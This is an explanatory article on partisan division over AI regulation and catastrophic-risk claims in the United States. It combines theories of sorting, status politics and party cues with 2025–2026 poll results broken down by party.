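# Political polarisation over AI regulation and catastrophic risk

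## What polarisation, sorting, interest politics and status politics mean

Political polarisation over artificial intelligence involves two disputes that tend to occur together. One is over how far governments should regulate the companies that build AI systems. The other is over catastrophic-risk claims, meaning claims that advanced AI could cause mass casualties, loss of human control or extinction. Most of the research on both disputes, and much of the open conflict, is American. Large majorities of both Democratic and Republican voters tell pollsters they favour some rules for AI, yet the parties' leaders increasingly oppose each other over those rules.

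Voters may not yet have divided over AI as their leaders have, or leaders may be fighting over something most voters have never thought about, in which case the agreement in the polls is real but weakly held. Social scientists developed theories that bear on both possibilities while studying earlier disputes over liquor, silver coinage and the hunt for communists. People may follow their material interests, defend the standing of their group, or take their position from their party. Choosing between these explanations requires a more exact description of the pattern of opinion than "polarised".

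### Opinions that spread and opinions that line up

Polarisation, in the strict sense, means that opinions move towards opposite ends of a scale. Suppose a survey asks people how strictly AI should be regulated, from 1 (no regulation) to 5 (very strict regulation), and everyone answers 3. If half of them later answer 1 and the other half 5, the public has polarised. This can happen without the parties moving apart. If Democrats and Republicans each split evenly between 1 and 5, the average answer in both parties is still 3.

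Sorting means that opinions line up with party, or with some other identity, even if the overall spread of opinion does not change. Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* (2009) describes the American case in its subtitle, "How Liberals Became Democrats and Conservatives Became Republicans". The simplest measure of sorting is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer.

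A headline figure can hide a lot of sorting. In a hypothetical survey of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 60 in each party support a rule that would make AI companies test their systems before release. A few years later, 75 of the Democrats and 45 of the Republicans support it. Overall support is still 60%, but the gap between the parties has grown from zero to 30 percentage points.

| | Support | Oppose | Total |
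|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Republicans | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Everyone | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Total support was 120 out of 200 before and is 120 out of 200 now, so a newspaper that printed only the total would report no change. The partisan gap has gone from 0 to 30 points. Statisticians express the link between party and opinion with the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when knowing people's party is no help in guessing their answer, and 1 when every Democrat stands on one side and every Republican on the other. To get it, multiply the two cells on one diagonal, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the four row and column totals multiplied together:

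phi = (75 × 55 − 25 × 45) / √(100 × 100 × 120 × 80) = 3,000 / 9,798 ≈ 0.31

Before the change, the top line was 60 × 40 − 40 × 60, which is zero. The spread of opinion on a yes-or-no question depends only on the overall split, which is the same in both years, so the change is sorting without polarisation.

That table could have come about in two ways. Fifteen Democrats may have begun to support the rule while 15 Republicans turned against it. Or nobody changed their mind about AI, and 15 supporters of the rule left the Republicans for the Democrats while 15 opponents went the other way. Finding out which happened requires interviewing the same people at both dates, rather than polling a fresh sample each time. The first explanation seems far more likely for a subject as new as AI, since few people choose a party for its views on software testing, but the table does not confirm this presumption.

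The parties can also differ by a wide gap when majorities of both agree. If 95 Democrats and 65 Republicans supported the rule, the gap would again be 30 points and phi would be higher, about 0.38, even though most people in both parties would support it. So "both parties want rules" and "party predicts what people think about the rules" can both be true. Much of the confused argument about AI polling comes from treating one statement as refuting the other.

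Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, however close or far apart the two sides are on policy. Shanto Iyengar, Gaurav Sood and Yphtach Lelkes brought the term into wide use with a 2012 article, *Affect, Not Ideology*. They used questions that don't mention policy, such as how warmly respondents feel towards the other party, or how they would feel if their child married one of its supporters. In *Uncivil Agreement* (2018), Lilliana Mason linked this dislike to a broader kind of sorting, in which party comes to coincide with race, religion and other identities. She argues that people can agree on a good deal of policy and still detest each other. This matters for AI because people can turn against a rule once it becomes associated with the other party, even if their view of the technology hasn't changed.

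### Stakes and standing

Interest politics is conflict over material gains and losses. In AI, these include profits, jobs, electricity bills and the legal costs of complying with new laws. Material interests can lead a business to support regulation, as when a large developer welcomes rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. When firms shape rules to serve themselves, economists call it regulatory capture. Firms can also spend on elections, often through super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

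Material self-interest is an obvious explanation for companies' political positions, but it explains ordinary voters' attitudes less well. *Status, Symbols, and Politics* (Mendelberg, 2022) draws on decades of American opinion research to argue that concrete self-interest, such as income, jobs or property, rarely explains people's political attitudes. Low-income citizens, for instance, did not demand more redistribution as income inequality rose. One long tradition in sociology offers honour as the missing explanation.

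The tradition begins with Max Weber, a German sociologist writing in the early twentieth century, who separated class, a person's position in a market, from status, the honour that others accord to a group. Weber remarked of status groups that "a specific style of life is expected from all those who wish to belong" (quoted in Hechter, 2004, *From Class to Culture*). In one of his examples, repeated in *Class Politics and Status Politics* (Gusfield, 1963), an army officer, a civil servant and a student may have very different incomes but the same status, because a common education has given them the same way of life. A status group can therefore include both rich and poor people, while people in the same class may despise each other's manners.

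American scholars turned this distinction into a theory of political conflict in the 1950s. They were writing against Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was then accusing officials, diplomats and professors of communist sympathies. Brinkley (1985), a historian, traces the 1955 collection *The New American Right* to a 1954 conference at Columbia University on the causes of McCarthyism. The collection's contributors included the historian Richard Hofstadter and the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset.

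Hofstadter had set out his version in a magazine essay, *The Pseudo-Conservative Revolt* (1954), which defined interest politics as the clash of material aims among groups and blocs, and status politics as a clash of "projective rationalizations arising from status aspirations and other personal motives". He thought that both go on all the time, but that interest politics is more prominent in hard times and status politics in prosperity, which was how he explained the status politics of the 1920s and the 1950s. Interest politics also leads more readily to policy demands. A jobless worker in a slump can support a relief programme, but a woman from an old family who sees new working-class housing surround her ancestral home has no bill to propose, so she complains and looks for scapegoats.

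Hofstadter's best argument against a purely economic reading concerned taxes. Taxes had become heavy, and some people wanted to repeal the income tax. But he pointed out that people with the same economic stake could differ politically. Of three people in the same tax bracket, one puts up with the tax and still supports welfare laws, another votes for ordinary conservatives, and only the third finds satisfaction in talk of conspiracy and treason. Lipset similarly argued, in a passage Gusfield quotes, that status movements appeal to people who resent their place in the order of prestige and want to keep or improve it, and that the successful ones have been irrational and have sought scapegoats.

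In this first form, the theory was close to a diagnosis. Gusfield's *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), a study of the American temperance movement, changed it in a way that matters for all later work by separating out what he called expressive politics, action that vents a feeling without aiming at a solution. His example was the attempt to explain lynchings in the American South as economic frustration over low cotton prices, taken out on victims who could not fight back. Status politics, by contrast, has a goal, and a group can win or lose. Class politics is conflict over the allocation of goods, and status politics is conflict over the allocation of prestige, meaning which group's way of life, judgement or authority a society publicly honours.

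Gusfield explains how people win prestige through politics by starting from small acts of deference. Holding a door for an employer saves the employer little effort, but it expresses who ranks above whom. Passing a law can likewise show deference to the winners and degrade the losers, whatever the law's practical effect. When John F. Kennedy was elected the first Catholic president in 1960, few sensible people expected the Pope to give the White House orders, but Protestants still lost the standing that came from being the only people who could hold the office.

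Gusfield's main case was Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. In Mendelberg's summary, immigrants who drank threatened rural, native-born Protestants' position as the people who set the country's norms, though not their livelihoods, and these Protestants turned to the state to confirm that position. Repeal then reversed that confirmation. A temperance member told Gusfield that leading people had once belonged to the movement, and that "today they'd be ashamed to belong".

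The theory tends to explain away material stakes. Gusfield treated the struggle over school desegregation as symbolic, arguing that token integration in northern cities changed few children's schooling but still conferred respect. The magazine editors who reprinted this passage call that reading insufficient, and they have a point, because better schools are also worth having for what they teach. A dispute can be about both honour and material goods, and Gusfield himself accepted that the two overlap.

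### What status is not

Mendelberg, a political scientist at Princeton, has restated the theory of status politics for a discipline that had mostly stopped using it. She defines status as "a collectively defined rank of social value". This requires a group to which people belong, widely shared beliefs about how much esteem the group deserves, and a ranking of groups. Much of her article distinguishes status from related concepts, which is useful because commentators on AI confuse them.

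Identity is the concept closest to status. Donghyun Danny Choi, Mathias Poertner and Nicholas Sambanis staged scenes in Europe in which a woman in distress wore either a cross or a hijab, and passers-by helped the woman in the hijab less often. The researchers attributed this to perceived difference. Mendelberg replies that people live peacefully with many differences, and that an identity becomes politically potent when people rank it. In her view, passers-by who withheld help were treating the woman as someone of lower worth. Both explanations fit the result, and the experiment had no condition that could distinguish between them.

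Mendelberg uses same-sex marriage to separate status from moral conviction. She argues that people who sincerely believe in marriage should want more of it, as missionaries want more converts. Opponents of same-sex marriage wanted to restrict marriage, which makes more sense if marriage confers esteem and sharing it would dilute that esteem. Mendelberg grants that morality can also be a motive in its own right. A religious opponent would say that she has misdescribed the belief, because they never counted same-sex unions as marriage.

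A group can gain status even while prejudice against it persists, as happened in parts of rural India. A constitutional amendment of 1993 reserved some village council offices for the Scheduled Castes, the groups at the bottom of the caste order. Simon Chauchard compared villages where the top post was reserved with similar villages where it was not. In the reserved villages, members of the Scheduled Castes gained few resources, and their higher-caste neighbours still thought them lazy and unintelligent. But those neighbours became more likely to believe that their own group would disapprove of hostile treatment, and less inclined to enforce the old exclusions.

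Material threat is the hardest to separate out. Research on immigration helps, because fear for jobs should grow with the number of immigrants. Mendelberg cites evidence that a sharp rise from a small base predicts hostility far better than the total number, and that such a rise makes people feel more culturally threatened but no more worried about jobs or crime.

### The trouble with other people's motives

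The main objection to this account is that status motives are easy to impute to opponents and hard to test. Hofstadter partly conceded this when he offered his thesis as "nothing more than a speculative hypothesis". He also applied it both to old Protestant families who were losing status and to the children of immigrants who were gaining it, and found the same politics in both groups. A theory that gives the same result in opposite cases is hard to disprove. Hofstadter also had a stake in the diagnosis, since he was an intellectual and listed intellectuals among the movement's favourite targets. Brinkley quotes him as saying that he wrote history out of his engagement with the present.

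In the next decade, the sociologists Anderson and Zelditch made the objection precise in *Rank Equilibration and Political Behavior*. They examined the claim that people whose ranks do not match, such as a well-paid graduate from a despised ethnic group, will want to change society. Gerhard Lenski had found support for this claim in Detroit, where people with mismatched ranks were more likely to vote Democratic and to hold liberal views on economic questions. Other researchers repeated the study in Winchester, Massachusetts, and in San Francisco, but did not find the difference.

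Anderson and Zelditch proposed an explanation. An office clerk who earns $6,000 a year may notice that a manual worker earns the same. If the clerk is 21 and expects promotion, this may not change the clerk's politics. A clerk with no such prospects may decide that unions have rigged wages and move to the right, or that office workers need a union too and move to the left. The same strain can lead to either response, depending on the ideas in circulation around the clerk and on whether colleagues would join a union. Standard surveys recorded neither, nor did they record whom people compared themselves with. Anderson and Zelditch therefore wanted a careful analysis of motives before anyone attributed an opinion to the defence of rank. In their example, a lack of education might explain a prejudice just as well.

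Defenders of the status account have several replies. One is Gusfield's approach, which avoids part of the problem by relying on public evidence rather than on what people were thinking. Anyone can examine speeches, ceremonies and the wording of statutes to judge whether a law publicly honours one group's way of life. This evidence can show what the law came to signify, but participants may still have supported it for other reasons.

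In experiments by Maureen Craig and Jennifer Richeson, white Americans who read about the growing share of other racial groups in the population moved towards conservative positions and parties. The effect disappeared when the researchers added a reassurance that white Americans would keep higher incomes and more wealth than other groups. Mendelberg counts this as evidence for status politics. It is good evidence that relative position matters, but it does less to rule out material interests, because the reassurance was about money.

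Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues found that people in the second-lowest income position are less willing to support redistribution, both in experimental games and in their views on government policy. Redistribution would give them more money, but they could lose their position above the only group poorer than them.

The strongest reply uses cases where the theories lead to different predictions. When Soviet forces left Lithuania in 1941, Lithuanians attacked Jews in Kaunas and elsewhere, but in Vilnius they attacked Poles. Roger Petersen, whose work Mendelberg relies on, argues that attackers driven by a constant hatred would have chosen the same victims everywhere, and that attackers driven by fear of real power would have chosen the Russians, who had run the occupation. In each place, the actual attackers chose a group that had recently risen above them. A pattern found after the event is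 weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand, but the method is sound and can be applied to AI. This would mean comparing people who have the same material stake but different standing, or the same standing but different stakes, to see which of the two their positions follow. The test should be applied to both sides, because a scientist who wants experts to decide which AI systems are safe may be defending a way of life, as may a rural opponent of a data centre.

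Status politics also needs status groups, and it is unclear whether AI has any. Hechter says these groups need boundaries that are hard to cross, organisations that can act, and members who are conscious of a shared culture. Churches and ethnic groups meet those conditions easily. Gusfield allowed for looser groups, which he called status collectivities, such as "cosmopolitans and locals", whose members share a style of life but have no association to speak for them. Divisions over AI look much more like that, at least outside the industry, so a status conflict would probably have to rely on existing organisations, most obviously the political parties.

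### Taking a position from a party

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that shows supporters which position is their party's. The standard account of party cues is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's model, most people do not have finished opinions about policy; they "make it up as they go along", as Cizmar (2011) writes in *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*. They hear messages from politicians and commentators, discard those they recognise as coming from the opposing side, and answer an interviewer's question by averaging the considerations that come to mind first.

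Under the model, when leaders of both parties send the same message, voters who follow politics closely drift towards it whatever their party. Once leaders split, those same voters split first and furthest, because they hear the message and know whose it is. People who pay little attention stay where they were. Observers should therefore see sorting that comes from cues begin among the well informed, which is a reason to doubt that more information will bring the parties together.

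Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, as Cizmar reports, objected that voters can follow their party's line only if they know what it is, and that many don't. Levendusky measured how clearly people see the parties' positions in several ways, including the share who see "important differences" between the parties and the share who can place Democrats to the left of the midpoint and Republicans to the right. When leaders in the same party contradict one another, as can easily happen on a new subject, the cue account leads us to expect little sorting because voters have no clear line to follow, whether or not people agree on the subject.

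Zaller's theory explains why voters follow cues from their leaders, but not why the leaders took their positions. Leaders may be responding to donors, protecting jobs in their constituencies, or seeking to honour one sort of voter over another. Even if a study finds that voters moved after their leaders did, interests or status could still explain the leaders' positions.

### Easy issues and hard issues

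*The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (Carmines and Stimson, 1980) distinguishes easy issues from hard ones, which helps explain why some subjects sort the public within months while others stay in committee for decades with little public attention. People can judge an easy issue by gut response to a symbol or a goal, but they have to weigh technical means to judge a hard one. Carmines and Stimson found that voters who respond to easy issues are no more sophisticated than voters who ignore issues altogether, contrary to the usual assumption that issue voters are better educated and better informed. They concluded that easy issues probably play a prominent part when the parties' coalitions realign.

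They gave three requirements for an easy issue, as Cizmar sets out. It is more symbolic than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has long been on the political agenda. Much AI law meets none of these requirements. A typical bill might apply only to frontier models, the most capable of their time, and identify them by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a developer's duties begin. Few people have a gut feeling about where to set that threshold. The same goes for preemption, in which federal law or action blocks or overrides state laws, at least while people discuss it as a question of which level of government should hold which power.

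A poll on an unfamiliar subject can show no partisan gap because respondents in both parties have no view and answer more or less at random. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that a large part of the public does roughly this on most issues. Later researchers blamed the questionnaires for the apparent randomness, and Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in 2008 that stable beliefs appear once analysts combine several questions on the same theme. Under either explanation, the lack of a partisan gap on a single unfamiliar question is poor evidence of consensus.

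Carmines and Stimson are inconsistent about whether a hard issue can become an easy one. They call the difference between the two types fundamental, but they also write that every issue has simple and complex facets and that which of them predominates is an empirical matter. Cizmar's dissertation agrees with the second statement. She argues that issues become easy through political talk, although politicians cannot frame every issue however they like.

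Her opening example is the American dispute over the gold standard in the 1890s, which was about whether the government should coin silver as well as gold. The question was highly technical and involved the money supply, export prices and the policies of foreign governments. Then, at the Democratic convention of 1896, William Jennings Bryan told the defenders of gold that they should not "crucify mankind upon a cross of gold". The dispute produced one of the few major realignments in American party history.

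Bryan's metaphor worked partly because it drew on an old grievance. Crop prices had been falling since the Civil War, farmers in the South and West owed money to banks in the East, and more currency would have made their debts easier to pay. They could tell which side they were on without understanding monetary theory. Bryan's speech connected an obscure instrument to that grievance, and in one sentence told labourers that their toil had dignity and that the bankers' demands were a sacrilege. Interest, status and political cues all favoured silver. AI regulation is new, so by the third requirement it ought to stay a hard issue for years. The silver case suggests it could become easy sooner, if voters connect a compute threshold or a preemption clause with the feelings they already have about big business, Washington or a foreign rival.

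Opinion on a technical subject may stay unsorted for a long time, then sort quickly once people have a symbol to judge and leaders show them which side is theirs. The symbol need not concern status. A higher electricity bill, for example, is purely material and very easy to judge.

### Telling the accounts apart

The three explanations often predict the same behaviour, so the useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ. If residents drop their opposition to a project once the developer pays them, their stake was probably the reason for it. A refusal proves less, because the offer may have been too small, residents may not have believed the promise, or their objection may have been a moral one that no payment could meet. The timing of opinion changes can also help separate the explanations. Voters who change their minds shortly after their leaders do are probably following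 a cue, unless the leaders anticipated the change from polls and moved first.

| Account | What positions follow | What would settle a dispute | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Material stakes: profits, jobs, bills, legal costs | Compensation, exemptions or a share of the gains | People with the same stake divide by party or way of life |
| Status | Whose judgement or way of life the rule honours | Symbolic recognition; side payments fail | Opponents accept money and drop demands for recognition |
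| Party cue | The party's leaders, with attentive voters moving first | An agreement between leaders | Voters hold still when their leaders move, or move before them |

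## American opinion polls on AI by party

Most Democrats and most Republicans told pollsters in 2025 and 2026 that they wanted AI regulated. The gap between the parties ranged from almost nothing to 65 percentage points, depending on the question. Opinion has begun to divide along party lines, but unevenly. Since 2024 the parties have swapped places on trust in the government to handle AI, but they remain fairly close on whether there should be strict rules.

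The polls vary in quality. Some pollsters recruit people at random. Pew Research Center does so from home addresses, and *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) draws on two of its surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of a similar panel at the University of Pennsylvania, and its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) adds a question about party leaders from the first round. Fox News (2026) samples from the national voter file and has a Democratic and a Republican firm run the poll jointly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) had the University of Georgia telephone likely voters in Georgia. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a national poll by the Associated Press and NORC, and The Pulse of NH's *Most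 Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

Other pollsters survey people who have signed up to take surveys, which is cheaper but relies more on statistical weighting. YouGov (2026), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* all use this method. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), four political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe their poll as nationally representative.

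| Poll | Date and sample | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | March 2025, 3,605 adults | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36 | 54 | 18 |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025, national | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025, national | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60 | 53 | 7 |
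| Anderson and Bishop | June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Program for Public Consultation | February 2026, 2,509 adults | Create a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 85 | 79 | 6 |
| Program for Public Consultation | February 2026, 2,509 adults | New AI that makes critical decisions must first pass a government test | 82 | 78 | 4 |
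| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation | 73 | 8 | 65 |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Coordinate with other countries on AI rather than act alone | about 60 | about 40 | about 20 |
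| YouGov | May–June 2026, adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Rutgers University | July–August 2026, 5,154 adults | Regulate AI strictly because of its risks | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Autumn 2026, adults | AI is developing too fast | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |
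| Atlanta Journal-Constitution | October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82 | 61 | 21 |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026, adults | High risk that AI leads to human extinction | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The smallest of these gaps may be due to chance. A poll of a thousand people includes only about 350 supporters of each party; the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in a sample of 1,007. With groups this small, sampling error alone can shift a gap by 6 or 7 points either way, and weighting adds to the error. The Fox News result of 83% against 77% is therefore compatible with no difference between the parties, but a 20-point gap is too large to explain this way.

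### How the question changes the gap

The parties are closest when pollsters describe a particular safeguard. The Program for Public Consultation found that 77% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans favoured government audits of AI systems already in use for decisions such as hiring and insurance claims. It also found that 88% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans favoured requiring labels on deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio generated by AI. About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

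The gap is wider when people judge what the government has done so far. Within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, Annenberg found a 22-point gap on whether the government had done "too little", and Rutgers found a 5-point gap on whether AI needed strict regulation. In the Annenberg poll, few people in either party thought there was too much regulation (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans), but 31% of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. A Republican can want strict rules and also believe that a Republican president is handling AI well. The Georgia question, which had a 21-point gap, was also about whether the government should do more than it does now.

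Democrats and Republicans differ less in what they expect from AI than in how they judge the government. In the same Annenberg survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, reports a similar pattern among local officials, who disagreed by party more over policy than over AI's likely effects. Even so, a majority of the Republican officials supported government regulation by 2023.

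In YouGov's early-summer poll, 65% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, and the parties were 5 points apart. In AP-NORC's autumn poll, 64% said so, but the parties were about 25 points apart. By then the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was arguing against one, so Republican voters may have followed his lead. The wider gap may also reflect a difference in method, since about one person in eight chose none of YouGov's three speeds, while nearly everyone chose one of AP-NORC's. Repeating either pollster's question would help to distinguish between these explanations.

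Most Democrats and Republicans support international cooperation on AI regulation, but the parties split when a poll offers acting independently as an alternative. In a Program for Public Consultation survey, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said the US should work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. When Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, and that Democrats trusted the EU more than they trusted the US.

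Republicans and Democrats also differ over competition with China, though less than politicians' speeches might suggest. In AP-NORC polling, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries such as China was highly important. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China", eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities in every group.

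Americans' answers about catastrophic risk from AI depend heavily on how strong a claim they are asked to accept. In 2025, 56% of Eichen and colleagues' sample thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In spring 2026, YouGov asked about the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. The partisan gap was 7 points on the threat to humanity and 16 on extinction, but these were different questions, so the figures do not show that opinion on catastrophic risk has become more partisan over time.

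The widest party gap that ABC reported on any risk was over economic inequality. Sixty-six percent of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would increase it, compared with 36% of Republicans. Similar majorities at every income level saw that risk, so party predicted the answers better than income did. Income is a crude measure of what someone stands to lose from AI, but the result fits an old partisan argument about inequality better than it fits personal material interest.

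Two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 midterms thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll reported in NDTV Profit. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that most voters expected more harm than good. Neither outlet breaks that answer down by party. The closest party breakdown is in the ABC poll from the month before, in which 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society.

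The largest gap appears when a question names politicians. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election to Trump, would have done a better job than he had on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. If the party groups are equal in size, the phi coefficient is 0.66, compared with 0.12 for Eichen and colleagues' question on strict regulation. The Harris question mostly measures loyalty, but the 65-point gap on AI regulation was still the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI, 22% of each party thought Harris would have done "about the same" as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Matt Levendusky of Annenberg, who wrote *The Partisan Sort*, called the relative lack of polarisation "particularly striking".

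### Does party matter once ideology is known?

After the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Eichen and colleagues wrote that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind on AI regulation". Their own figures for the two parties were 66% and 54%, a larger gap than chance would normally produce in a national poll of ordinary size.

The paper based its claim on two findings. The first, that majorities of both parties favoured strict regulation, is true but compatible with sorting. The second was that party identity had no significant effect after controls for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. Controlling for ideology can hide a party difference, because most American liberals are Democrats and most American conservatives are Republicans.

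Suppose that 70% of liberals and 50% of conservatives want strict regulation, whatever their party. Suppose also that four-fifths of Democrats are liberals and four-fifths of Republicans are conservatives, with the rest of each party on the other side. Support in each party is then:

Democrats: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Republicans: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

In this invented example, liberal Republicans and liberal Democrats are equally likely to want strict rules, so a statistical model that holds ideology constant would correctly find that party has no effect. The parties would still be 12 points apart, and that raw gap measures sorting, whatever its cause.

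The regression is more useful as evidence about causes. If Republican voters had been following a strong cue from their leaders in April 2025, they should have answered differently from equally conservative people who were not Republican. Eichen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. This is weak evidence against the party-cue account at that date, because a modest effect can fail to reach significance and their article gives neither the size of the estimate nor its margin of error.

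Ideology may not explain the partisan gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted agreement that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more supportive. The analysis combined all seven countries, so it could miss a divide in one of them. Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is also a much weaker position than wanting the government to regulate it strictly.

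### Costs, briefings and advocates

Some pollsters want a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute says that it educates policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight of catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and its sister organisation builds support for legislation. The institute's *New Polling* (2026) found that 81% of likely voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% preferred no regulation. The question attached no downside to guardrails, and the alternative was an extreme position that few people hold. The result shows that these voters reject having no rules, but not how much they would give up for strict ones.

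Support for regulation can fall when a question mentions a drawback, but the size of the drop varies. In a Rutgers poll, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fox News asked about roughly the same trade-off, and 80% of voters put the public interest ahead of innovation. "Protecting the public" is probably easier to agree with than "strictly regulated". The two national totals differ by about 20 points, while the gap between the parties is 5 points in one poll and 6 in the other.

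*Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (MassINC Polling Group, 2026) reports that 59% of respondents chose government oversight of companies deploying "models that create serious risks". Choosing that answer meant accepting that the risks exist. The title of the results file, MassINC (2026), includes the words "Anthropic AI Regs", which suggests a connection with the AI developer Anthropic but does not establish who paid for the poll.

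In a survey by Morning Consult and the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the technology industry, 49% of registered voters said Trump's AI policies served a pro-Big Tech agenda, according to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026). The question measures opinion of Trump as well as of AI policy.

The Program for Public Consultation says that neither it nor its partners advocate policies or endorse candidates, but its method still favours agreement because respondents read a briefing before they answer. Its questionnaire describes AI's benefits and then concerns about it, including that bad actors could use it to take down energy grids or take control of military weapons systems (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). Briefing people on an unfamiliar subject is reasonable, since a considered answer is worth more than a guess. But most voters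 never read such a briefing, and they hear about AI from politicians and news outlets they already like or dislike.

The selection of topics is a more serious limitation. The programme's organisers chose the policies in its 2026 series because earlier surveys had consistently found majorities of both parties in favour. The series is therefore useful for identifying policies that both parties support, but it cannot show how often the parties agree.

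### The same questions over time

Only repeated questions can show whether the public is sorting by party. The 12-point gap on strict regulation in 2025 and the 5-point gap in 2026 are not evidence that the parties are converging, because Rutgers and the Massachusetts team used different wording and different samples. Pew, Rutgers and Annenberg have each repeated questions of their own. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's latest results, from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

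In the last column below, a minus sign means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

| Source | Answer | First reading | Later reading | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI | 2023: D 46, R 59 | 2025: D 51, R 50 | −13 to +1 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024: D 54, R 70 | 2026: D 74, R 61 | −16 to +13 |
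| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024: D 59, R 60 | 2026: D 65, R 53 | −1 to +12 |
| Rutgers University | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Late 2024: D 56, R 45 | Summer 2026: D 44, R 56 | +11 to −12 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Spring 2026: D 77, R 53 | Summer 2026: D 80, R 58 | +24 to +22 |

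In both years, 59% of adults lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Democrats became more sceptical and Republicans less so, but the shifts cancelled out, so the national total doesn't show this sorting by party. Rutgers found the same pattern in confidence in AI itself, which stayed at 46% overall while the more confident party became the less confident one.

Republicans and Democrats both seem to trust the government more when their own party runs it. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more doubtful. By March 2025, two months after Trump returned to the White House, Anderson and Bishop found that Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the US to regulate AI. That June, 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats told Fox News that the government could regulate AI properly. The change of president seems to explain the reversal, because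 voters had hardly had time to see how a new AI policy worked, and their own stake in AI cannot have reversed along party lines so quickly.

This partisanship doesn't necessarily come from party cues about AI policy. People may think better of any agency under a president they support, and the effect could reverse at the next change of government. Doubts about companies are harder to explain this way, since the same firms are building AI under either president. Partisanship may affect those doubts through the firms' relations with the White House, because Trump has publicly promoted the industry, but Pew did not ask people for their reasons.

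Republicans had been more worried about AI than Democrats since 2021, when only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Democratic worry then rose steadily and Republican worry fell after 2023, so the parties were almost equally worried in June 2025, as the two trends crossed.

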